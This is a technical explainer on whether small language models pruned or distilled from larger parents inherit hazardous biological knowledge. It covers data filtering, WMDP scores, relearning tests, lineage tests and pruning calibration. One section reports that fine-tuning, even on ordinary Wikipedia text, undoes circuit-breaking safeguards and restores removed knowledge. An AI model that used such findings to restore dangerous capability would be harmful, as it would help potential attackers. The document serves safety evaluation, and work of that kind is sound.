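# Hazardous knowledge that small models inherit from larger parents through pruning and warm starts

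## How small models are made from large ones, and what data filtering does

A small language model is one that can run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card. The size limit is not strict, but most people in the field would put it somewhere below ten billion parameters. Some developers train small models from scratch. Many others make them by removing parts of a larger model that they or another company has already trained, because this takes much less computing and tends to give a better model for its size. Meta made its Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters this way, as Nvidia did with its Minitron family.

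A small model made from a larger one inherits much of what the larger one learned, which is why developers make it this way. If the larger model learned something that could help somebody build a biological weapon, the small model may inherit some of that too, and a developer who publishes it cannot recall the copies. The usual precaution is to keep hazardous text out of the training data, but for a model pruned from a larger one, this covers only the text used after pruning.

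### Weights, pretraining and the two ways to begin

A language model is a network of simple arithmetic units, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The procedure aims to reduce the loss, which is −log p(next token) averaged over the text.

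After a model has trained on several hundred billion tokens, its weights hold grammar, reasoning habits and many facts. These are spread over billions of numbers, with no index that would let someone find and delete what the model knows about anthrax. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

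A model's weights need values before training begins. In a random start, the developer sets them to random numbers, so the model inherits nothing from an earlier one. In a warm start, the developer starts with weights that another model has already learned. The larger trained model is the parent model, and the small model is the student model, whichever way it began.

### Pruning, retraining and distillation

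Pruning means removing parts of a trained network. A model of about seven billion parameters might have 32 layers, each of which passes 4,096 numbers, or channels, to the next for every token. Depth pruning removes whole layers, so dropping 16 of the 32 removes about half the parameters. Width pruning keeps the layers and removes channels. Most weights sit in matrices whose rows and columns both shrink when the network gets narrower, so cutting the width by a quarter leaves roughly 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of them. Sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the matrices without changing the matrices' shape. In all three cases, the pruning ratio is the share of the parent's parameters that the developer removes.

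Developers usually choose which parts of a model to prune by an importance score, such as the size of a weight or the rise in loss on a sample of ordinary text when a layer is removed. These scores don't measure subject matter unless someone designs them to.

A freshly pruned network performs poorly, so the developer retrains it with more next-token prediction, usually on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A modern parent may have been trained on trillions.

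Many developers add distillation, in which the student learns to match a teacher's output probabilities as well as the text itself. After pruning, the teacher is usually the parent. The common objective is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary:

$$D_{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives 0.7 to Canberra, 0.2 to Sydney and 0.1 to everything else, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.18, and training pushes it towards zero. Ordinary training would use only the word that came next in the document, whereas distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities for words that never appeared.

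"Forward" means that the divergence is weighted by the teacher's probabilities. This weighting heavily penalizes the student for giving almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Filtering the retraining text doesn't change the teacher. If the teacher was trained on hazardous documents, its probabilities on a harmless article about vaccines still come from a network that learned from those documents.

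### Measuring hazardous knowledge by proxy

In this literature, hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would materially help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A public test of that knowledge would itself be a hazard, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses proxy questions instead. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, on the reasoning that a model ignorant of these will also lack most of the dangerous material itself. For instance, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole effort cost over $200,000.

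Some evidence suggests that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of more sensitive material. Experts pulled 122 biosecurity questions from the set because they were too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. The comparison covered only two models and one removal method.

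Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses randomly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (score − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 43% then corresponds to knowing the answers to about 24% of the questions, rather than nearly half. This estimate is crude because a model with partial knowledge can rule out some options.

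According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They caution that a high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because it may still be unable to put the facts together in the right order.

The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions, and the wording of the options gives away some of the answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and that three capable models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the options. So a model could score in the forties on the full set without knowing the biology.

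They made two stricter versions. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, leaving a "robust" set of 868. The second is a cloze (fill-in) version of 1,076 questions, where the options never appear together in the prompt. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrects for length, and takes the highest. Chance is 25% there as well. The choice of version matters a good deal when someone claims that a small model lacks this knowledge.

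### Data filtering in the Deep Ignorance study

Data filtering removes documents or individual tokens on a hazardous subject from the data before training begins. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading laboratories do some filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found no developer that had published precisely what it removed, how much, and with what effect. Their study, a collaboration between the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most detailed public test of filtering on biological knowledge.

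The filter works in two steps. First, software searches every document for terms on a blocklist. To build the list, the researchers had a large language model extract specialist terms from about 15,000 papers on the proxy subjects, and kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. This left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. Then a small text classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the remaining documents, and the filter removes only those that score above a threshold.

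The blocklist alone catches about 98% of the proxy documents, but it also flags many harmless ones. On a test mix that included ordinary web pages, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were on the target subject. The classifier restores some of the harmless documents. Even the most demanding version of the pipeline added less than 1% to the training computation.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from random weights, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion formed an "annealing" stage, in which developers restart the learning rate and train on richer material, here including many scientific papers and question-and-answer sets. All the models had the same architecture and training settings, so differences between them come from the data.

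The researchers varied the filter by stage. In the table below, "blocklist" means runs that removed everything the first step caught, and "two-step" means runs that used the classifier to choose which of those documents to remove. The last column is the average score on four tests of general ability: MMLU (academic subjects), PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (plausible continuations).

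| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio robust | WMDP-Bio cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Two-step | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Two-step | Two-step | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Two-step | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Every filtered model scores at chance on the cloze questions, but all score above chance on the multiple-choice questions. By the formula above, knowledge falls from about 24% of the multiple-choice questions to between 12% and 16%, so roughly half of it, or of whatever else produces the score, remains. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the best filters bring WMDP-Bio to near-random chance. That is fair for the cloze version but overstates the drop on the multiple-choice version.

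O'Brien and colleagues suspected that unfamiliarity with exam questions might be lowering the filtered models' scores, so they fine-tuned on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had also been filtered with the blocklist. The filtered and unfiltered models each gained about two points, which left the gap between them at roughly ten points.

Filtering barely reduces general ability. MMLU drops from 44.9% to 43.2% under the strictest filter and is unchanged under the blocklist-then-two-step version, which the paper calls the "weak filter". The weak-filter model has a higher average across the four general tests, but almost all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, which rose by seven points while the other three barely changed.

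The four filtered runs are also hard to rank because their robust scores span less than three points, and with 868 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points either way.

The table lacks the run most relevant to anyone starting from an existing parent, in which a model is pretrained on unfiltered text and only the last stage, annealing, uses filtered data. Every filtered run filtered both stages. The missing run would be the closest this design could come to retraining an unfiltered parent on clean data, and its 50 billion tokens of annealing would fall within the usual range for retraining after pruning. O'Brien and colleagues have released the unfiltered model as it stood after 500 billion tokens, so the run is possible. Based on their figures for a full run, it would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours. It would only approximate the case of a small student, because it would involve no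 pruning.

Filtering had limits even for these models. The unfiltered model's score was low to begin with, at 53% on the full WMDP-Bio set, against 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary open model of similar size. And when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering keeps facts out of the weights but leaves the ability to use a supplied text intact. Casper and colleagues also note that OpenAI's researchers found a filter ineffective for the company's open model gpt-oss, and conclude that results may depend on implementation details that model documentation often leaves out.

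### Latent knowledge and the relearning test

A model that scores at chance on a test may lack the knowledge being tested, or the knowledge may sit in its weights in a form that ordinary questions do not bring out. In the second case the knowledge is called latent, and the model regains it with much less training than a model that never had it would need.

The relearning test shows whether a model still has latent knowledge of a removed subject. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on that subject and watches how fast its score recovers. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measures this speed as n, the number of fine-tuning tokens a model needs before its loss on the subject matches that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The natural baseline for a student is a filtered-from-scratch model, meaning one of the same size trained from a random start on filtered data only. If the student's n is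 close to the baseline's, the student holds no useful remnant of the knowledge, but if it is a small fraction of the baseline's, the knowledge was latent.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a long version of this test. They fine-tuned their models on the biology papers collected for WMDP as material to be forgotten, going through the set twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs adjusted all the weights, and the other two trained only a small add-on (a method known as LoRA). One run took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. EleutherAI calls this "tamper-resistance" rather than robustness, meaning that the score stays below the unfiltered baseline throughout the attack, though it may rise.

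The researchers also applied circuit breaking, a treatment after training that scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text, to the unfiltered model. It had matched or beaten filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but fine-tuning on the biology papers returned the model's score to the baseline after a small part of the attack. Circuit breaking also failed under fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not selected for biology. The filtered models gained nothing from WikiText. This is some of the clearest evidence of latent knowledge in the literature, because an attacker could restore the knowledge without any hazardous data. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the filtered models' slower recovery to a real absence of the knowledge, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight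 Models*, dispute that removed information alone accounts for the gap.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone equipped to run a hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers expect high-quality hazardous training text to be scarcer than compute.

The amount of text needed to relearn filtered knowledge in one study also does not predict the amount needed in another. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of 113 million to about one billion parameters from scratch, with a fifth of the corpus filtered out and medicine standing in for the hazardous subject. The filtered models needed only about 0.1 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues used some three thousand times as much text without closing the gap between their filtered and unfiltered models. Glarou and Jaggi's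 models were far smaller, medicine overlaps heavily with the biology that stayed in their corpus, and they measured loss on running text rather than exam accuracy, any of which could have contributed to the different result. A claim that a model "resists 300 million tokens" is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to a model trained from scratch on filtered data and put through the identical attack.

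### Where a pruned student differs

All of the filtered models in these experiments started from random weights, so they had no hazardous knowledge to remove, and filtering only had to keep the hazardous facts out of the training text. Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave on the missing subject. That is harmless for a model that starts from random weights, but a student pruned from an unfiltered parent starts with weights that already encode the subject, and nothing in the filtered retraining text is aimed at erasing that knowledge.

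The knowledge might disappear anyway, since pruning destroys part of the network and training on a hundred billion tokens about other subjects may overwrite much of what is left. It might also survive in a form that a multiple-choice test misses, or return through distillation from the parent. Deep Ignorance does not show which of these would happen, because none of the models in the study inherited anything from a parent. A developer needs to know whether a pruned student, retrained only on filtered text, takes as long to relearn the subject as a same-size model trained on filtered text from scratch, and if not, how much less time it needs.

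## Tracing what a small model was built from

That comparison requires knowing whether the student inherited its weights and, if so, from which model. Developers often publish enough documentation to trace the student to its parent, as with Nvidia's Minitron, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's Ministral 3. The teacher used in retraining is sometimes a different model from the parent, so both need tracing.

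### Nvidia's Minitron models

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, started from Nemotron-4 15B, an Nvidia model with 15.6 billion parameters, pretrained on eight trillion tokens. They ran 1,024 random samples of the training data through it, recorded how strongly each attention head, neuron and channel responded, and removed those with the weakest responses. This reduced the network's width from 6,144 channels to 4,096 and kept all 32 layers.

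Several architectures would have met the target size, so Muralidharan and colleagues briefly retrained 15 candidates on 1.8 billion tokens each before choosing one to train fully. The result, Minitron 8B, is about 46% smaller than its 15B parent. Its full retraining took 94 billion tokens and trained it only to match the parent's probabilities. The researchers dropped the ordinary next-token loss because the model did better without it.

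Minitron 4B was pruned from Minitron 8B, which had itself been pruned from a 15B model. The 15B model served as the teacher both times. In a trial that retrained each version on 100 billion tokens, pruning in two steps gave 42.5% on MMLU, compared with 37.8% for pruning directly from 15B to 4B. The 4B model has 73.3% fewer parameters than the 15B model.

The 94 billion retraining tokens are 1.2% of the parent's eight trillion. The 4B model's weights went through both rounds of retraining, so its figure is nearer 2.4%. That is enough only because the student starts from the parent's weights. A 4B model with a random start still scored near chance on MMLU after 400 billion tokens. The retraining text came from the parent's pretraining data and a later curated set. If the parent was trained on hazardous biology, the student may well have been trained on some of it again.

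In a second paper, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) applied the method to models from other companies, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. Both parents were trained on proprietary datasets that Nvidia never had. Because a teacher gives poorer guidance on text unlike its own training data, they fine-tuned each parent on about 100 billion tokens of Nvidia's data before or during distillation, a step they called "teacher correction".

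The two students cut from Llama 3.1 8B have 4.5 billion parameters each. One kept all 32 layers but shrank from 4,096 channels to 3,072, while the other lost 16 consecutive layers. Each was then retrained on 94 billion tokens. A developer who filtered that text would control about 0.6% as many tokens as the 15 trillion on which Meta trained the parent. For a student cut from the corrected parent, including the tokens used for the correction raises the share to about 1.3%.

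Sreenivas and colleagues pruned Mistral NeMo from 12.2 to 8.4 billion parameters and retrained it on 380 billion tokens. They advertise this as 40 times fewer tokens than training from scratch, but they are comparing it with the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1. They leave Mistral NeMo's own token count blank, so nobody can work out the share for this student from their paper.

### Meta's Llama 3.2

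According to Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company pruned both small models from Llama 3.1 8B in a single step. They have 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters, so pruning removed about 85% and 60% of the parent. Meta then trained them on the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, though neither small model inherited weights from the 70B model.

Meta says it trained the models on "up to" nine trillion tokens but gives no separate figure for each. That is up to 60% of the parent's token count and about a hundred times the 94 billion Nvidia used. The recipe is most of a full pretraining run with a warm start. Training the two models took 830,000 GPU-hours, and computing the teachers' outputs took another 86,000.

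Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model that screens prompts and responses for unsafe content, is a pruned version of Llama 3.2 1B. Tracing what its weights have learned from means going back through two parent models and also considering the 70B teacher.

### Mistral's Ministral 3

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of the three recipes, which the French company Mistral calls Cascade Distillation. Mistral pruned Mistral Small 3.1 from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion and retrained the result. It then repeated the process to get from 14B to 8B, and from 8B to 3B.

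At each stage, Mistral ranked layers by how much each one changed the size of the signal passing through it. To narrow the network, it used principal component analysis to find and keep the directions along which the internal signals vary most. Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher at every size. The larger Mistral Medium 3 worked less well as a teacher in pretraining, but Mistral used it later when fine-tuning the models to follow instructions. The 3B reasoning model also learned from a third teacher, Magistral Small 1.2. All the students have a 410-million-parameter image encoder that Mistral copied from the parent and never updated.

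Liu and colleagues give the training budget as one to three trillion tokens but don't give the parent's. They describe the whole cascade as continued pretraining of the parent, with pruning along the way.

The students' scores suggest that they lost more factual knowledge than skill. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the parent scores 79.3% and the 14B, 8B and 3B students score 74.9%, 68.1% and 59.2%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, every student scores higher than the parent. These tests cover general knowledge, and Mistral reports none on hazardous subjects.

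| Student | Parent and its pretraining tokens | Removed | Retraining tokens, and share of parent's | Teacher in pretraining | Hazard filtering of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | Nemotron-4 15B, 8T | 46% | 94B, 1.2% | Nemotron-4 15B | None described; student reuses parent's data |
| Minitron 4B | Nemotron-4 15B through Minitron 8B | 73% | 94B + 94B, 2.4% | Nemotron-4 15B | As above |
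| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama 3.1 8B, 15T | 44% | 94B, 0.6% | Llama 3.1 8B after correction | Nvidia had no access to parent's data; none described for student's |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | Mistral NeMo 12B, not given | 31% | 380B, unknown | Mistral NeMo 12B after correction | As above |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B, 15T | 60% | Up to 9T, up to 60% | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | None described for either |
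| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B, 15T | 85% | Up to 9T, up to 60% | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | None described for either |
| Ministral 3 14B, 8B, 3B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B, not given | 42%, 67%, 88% | 1T to 3T, unknown | Mistral Small 3.1 | None described for either |

The last column covers what the makers wrote about the students. A parent's own technical report may describe filtering that those documents leave out, so it is the next source to check. Text used late in training can affect a model's weights more than the same amount used early, so a token share of 0.6% does not mean that 99.4% of the parent's knowledge survives.

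### What the makers disclose about hazards

The most explicit statement about hazardous knowledge in any of these small models is in the model card for Llama 3.2, the summary document Meta publishes with the weights. Meta calls the 1B and 3B models "smaller and less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1". It tested Llama 3.1 70B and 405B for chemical and biological "uplift", meaning whether a model helps a malicious person plan or carry out an attack, and then "determined that such testing also applies to the smaller 1B and 3B models". The card reports no such test on the small models or on their 8B parent.

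This is a reasonable argument about risk, because if a 405-billion-parameter model gives an attacker little help, a model 330 times smaller should give less. But Meta claims in the section that the finding from the larger tests carries over without stating what that finding was. The argument is also no evidence that the small models lack hazardous knowledge. They inherited weights from the 8B model and learned from the 70B model's probabilities, so the descent that Meta cites as reassurance is also how such knowledge would have reached them.

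Meta also based its cyber finding for the small models on tests of the 405B model, and "broadly" believes that the result holds for them. Nvidia publishes its own version of the model card, which leaves the 405B model out of the cyber paragraph. Someone who read only that version would probably conclude that Meta had tested the 1B and 3B models directly. Nvidia's version also adds fields for the data collection and labelling methods, both marked "Unknown".

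The card describes the pretraining data as "a new mix of publicly available online data" with a cutoff of December 2023. The only screening Meta describes is of the prompts and responses it used for fine-tuning.

Disclosure law helps little with this tracing so far. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A company that modifies somebody else's model has to summarise only the data it added. The European Commission's template for the summary includes the original model's name and a link to that model's summary, if one exists.

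The modifier may not have to provide even that. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, it takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, with a suggested threshold of more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, the retraining, the teacher's part in it and the teacher correction add up to roughly 1% of the original's compute, if compute scales with tokens times parameters. The Act also gives providers of models released before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo and Mistral Small 3.1, until August 2027 to publish a summary. The template asks providers how they removed illegal content, but this doesn't cover ordinary virology papers, which are legal.

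### Testing for a common origin

When a model has no useful documentation, its configuration file is the easiest clue to check. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B has 32 attention heads of 128 channels each, or 4,096 in total, but the network is only 3,072 channels wide. A designer starting from scratch would often divide the width by the number of heads and get 96 channels per head. The 128 is left over from the parent model. Such a mismatch is only a hint, because some developers choose the head size independently of the width.

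Comparing the weights gives much firmer evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that two models began from independent random starts. The method works because the hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so shuffling them and their connecting weights to match leaves the model's output unchanged. Which unit ends up in position 17 therefore depends on the random start, and there is no reason for it to resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model. In a fine-tuned descendant, unit 17 still resembles unit 17 of the ancestor.

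The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures how well the pairing follows the original order. If the two models are independent, the order should be random, so the result gives an exact p-value, the probability of an agreement this close by chance. Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of those pairs included Llemma, a mathematics model made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of the tokens in Llama 2's original pretraining.

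That version requires both models to have the same shape, which rules out most pruned students, and it fails if the units are shuffled. For these cases, Zhu and colleagues rely on each unit having two sets of incoming weights that must stay together when units are reordered. They pair up the two models' units twice, once by each set of weights, and check whether the pairings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but across 141 independent pairs of models its output spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as a true p-value would. It also worked when they replaced feed-forward blocks, one layer at a time, with new ones trained from scratch to imitate them.

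This test traced each layer of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B to the layer of Llama 3.1 8B it came from. Both models had lost most of the parent's parameters and then trained on up to nine trillion tokens, so signs of origin can survive far more retraining than most developers could pay for. The match shows where the layers came from, but it doesn't measure what knowledge they retain.

The rate of false alarms depends on the cutoff. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starts, and compared them at four points in training. At the last point, after 18 billion tokens, the second test gave a p-value of 0.027, so the customary 5% cutoff would have wrongly marked the two as related. Among the 21 Llama models, every related pair had a p-value too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. An evaluator can therefore use a much stricter cutoff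 and lose very little ability to detect related models.

In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) use a simpler measure. For each of the first eight layers, they multiply the two attention matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and extract numbers from the product that shuffling cannot change. They then add up the differences between the two models' numbers and count the models as related if the total is below 24. Fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B on 500 and 700 billion tokens scored about 12.7, and the closest unrelated model scored 34.5.

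Pruned students score closer to the threshold. Sheared-Llama-1.3B, which other researchers pruned from Llama 2 7B, scored 23.25 before retraining and 16.8 after. An evaluator who tested it before retraining would have detected its parentage by less than one point. None of the 65 comparisons between unrelated models fell below 24, but Zhang, Xu and Zheng set the threshold after seeing the gap between related and unrelated models. Zero false positives in 65 comparisons is also roughly compatible with a true rate of 4% or 5%.

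Other published tests have the opposite fault of often marking independent models as related. Zhang, Xu and Zheng found this in REEF, an earlier test that compares internal activity, and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports it in another earlier method. The 2026 paper's own test reached an AUC of 0.977 on the Llama 3 family, meaning that a randomly chosen related pair would score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 97.7% of the time.

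The meaning of "robust to pruning" depends on how much the testers pruned. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a fingerprint that the owner plants in a model before release, and tests it after removing 5% or 20% of the weights. The students in the table above lost between 31% and 88% of theirs.

When evaluators can see a model's outputs but not its weights, they have weaker tools. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a suspect model's next-token predictions on random prompts with those of its possible parent, then checks whether the two agree more often than the suspect does with models known to be unrelated. The control group matters a good deal. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama, a direct descendant of Llama 2, differ more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models do. The method also assumes that derivation changes a model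 only slightly, which is doubtful for a student that has lost most of its parameters and been trained on trillions of new tokens.

The best recent figures for an output-only test come from *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026). Across 770 pairs of models, the test caught 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. The pairs cover many kinds of weight change, so the overall figure doesn't show how well the test works on heavily pruned students.

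A 1% error rate is acceptable when the evaluator already suspects one parent. If they have no suspect and try 50 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to sort pairs of models into those with independent origins, those from the same series and those with a shared base, instead of returning only a yes or no for one named source. Even a correct match doesn't show which model came first, so the evaluator has to work that out from release dates and sizes. Two fine-tunes of the same ancestor are also as "related" as a parent and its student.

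None of the weight tests can rule out inheritance through a teacher. Zhu and colleagues define a student with its own random start as independent even if it learned entirely from another model's outputs. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tests lineage on models of about 30 million parameters, also counts distilled students as unrelated. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text written by its own larger model, R1. Zhang, Xu and Zheng's measure puts them within five points of their Qwen and Llama parents but doesn't detect R1's influence. A model trained from scratch on filtered data would pass all these weight tests, and so would a student that began from random weights and learned from an unfiltered teacher. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the developer's statement about which teacher it used, or a test of the knowledge itself.

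## Measuring what pruning removes before any retraining

An evaluator can test for hazardous knowledge as soon as the developer has pruned the model. The model has not trained on any new text by then, so any loss comes from the pruning alone. What the pruned model loses depends on how the method chooses which parts of the parent to keep, and most methods base that choice on how the parent responds to a small sample of text.

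### How pruning methods choose what to keep

The developer runs a sample of text, called the calibration text, through the parent and records the activations, which are the numbers that pass through each channel. These form a table X with one row for every token and one column for every channel. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for six pruning methods, four of which cover the main approaches.

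Nvidia's width pruning scores channel j by the overall size of its activations and keeps the channels with the highest scores:

$$s_j = \|X_{:,j}\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_t X_{t,j}^2}$$

Nvidia's depth pruning removes a block of k consecutive layers. For each possible starting layer i, the developer skips the block and measures the loss L on the calibration text D. The block to remove is the one whose absence raises the loss least:

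$$i^\star = \arg\min_i \left[ L(\theta \text{ without layers } i \text{ to } i+k-1;\, D) - L(\theta;\, D) \right]$$

Wanda, a sparse method, scores single weights. The weight W_ij connects input channel j to output i, and its score is its own size times the size of the activations it receives. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores:

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_{:,j}\|_2$$

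SparseGPT, also sparse, aims to keep each layer's output as close as possible to what it was. It seeks a mask m, which sets some weights to zero, and new values Ŵ for the remaining weights, that together minimise the reconstruction error:

$$\| X W^\top - X (\hat{W} \odot m)^\top \|_F^2$$

An exact search would take too long, so SparseGPT scores each weight by W_ij² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]_jj, where λ is a small constant. The score is roughly the squared weight times the part of channel j's activity that the other channels cannot reproduce. A weight on a channel that mostly duplicates other channels gets a low score, and when SparseGPT removes such a weight, it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

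The calibration text enters all four formulas, as X or as D, and it can change which weights Wanda removes. In an invented example, Wanda has to remove one of two weights that feed the same output. The first weight is 0.2, and its channel has an activation of 1 on each of 100 calibration tokens, so the norm is 10 and the score is 2. The second is 0.8, but its channel responds only to text about toxicology, with an activation of 2, and the sample has one such token. Its norm is 2 and its score is 1.6, so Wanda removes the larger weight. If ten of the 100 tokens were about toxicology, the second weight's norm would be about 6.3 and its score about 5.1, and Wanda would remove the first weight. Real channels usually respond to a mixture of subjects, which weakens the effect.

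The calibration samples are small. Xu, Lu and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia passages, about 8.4 million tokens, for Nvidia's two methods. For Wanda and SparseGPT they used 128 passages, about a million tokens, from C4, a large collection of web pages. A developer who filters a hundred billion tokens of retraining data could run the same filter over the calibration text with almost no extra compute.

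### How much the calibration text matters

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, used SparseGPT to set 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights to zero, without retraining. They varied only the source of the calibration text, using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens each time. The table gives the pruned model's score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over the tests in each group. "General" covers factual recall (TriviaQA) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA).

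| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Wikipedia | 56.4 | 82.0 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| MetaMath (worked mathematics problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mix weighted towards code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Even mix of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

With the default web text, the model lost practically all its ability to write code. When a quarter of the sample was code, it kept about half. The commonsense scores barely changed, which helps explain why earlier work found that the choice of text hardly mattered. Those scores also come from multiple-choice tests and aren't corrected for guessing. The original model gets about 81% on both tests, one with two options and the other mostly with four, so a model that guessed at random would still keep about 46% of the original score on average.

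The effect of the calibration text depends on the pruning method and on how much the developer removes. With SparseGPT, the even mix beat C4 by 4.6 points on the average of the four groups at 30% sparsity and by 18.8 points at 60%. With Wanda, it led by only 3.8 points at 60%. One likely reason for the difference is that SparseGPT uses the calibration text twice, to choose which weights to remove and to recompute the ones that remain. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights without using calibration text, kept an average of 9.5% of the original scores, compared with 40.0% for SparseGPT with C4.

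Studies that report averages over general tests find much smaller effects. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the width-pruning method FLAP, reports that switching the calibration text between C4 and Wikipedia changes average accuracy by about one point either way. But accuracy on one test, HellaSwag, dropped from 52.1% to 43.7%. In *GRASPrune* (2026), a similar comparison on Llama 2 7B gave average accuracies between 58.6% and 61.4% for three calibration sources. But the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text, where lower is better) on one of those sources, the Penn Treebank, was 15 when the researchers had calibrated on it, against 43 and 48 with the other two.

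*Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found that calibrating on C4 reliably produces sound pruned models, but that C4 is not the best choice. The amount of calibration text can also matter. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B's mathematics performance dropped 17.9% under SparseGPT when the calibration sample was smaller.

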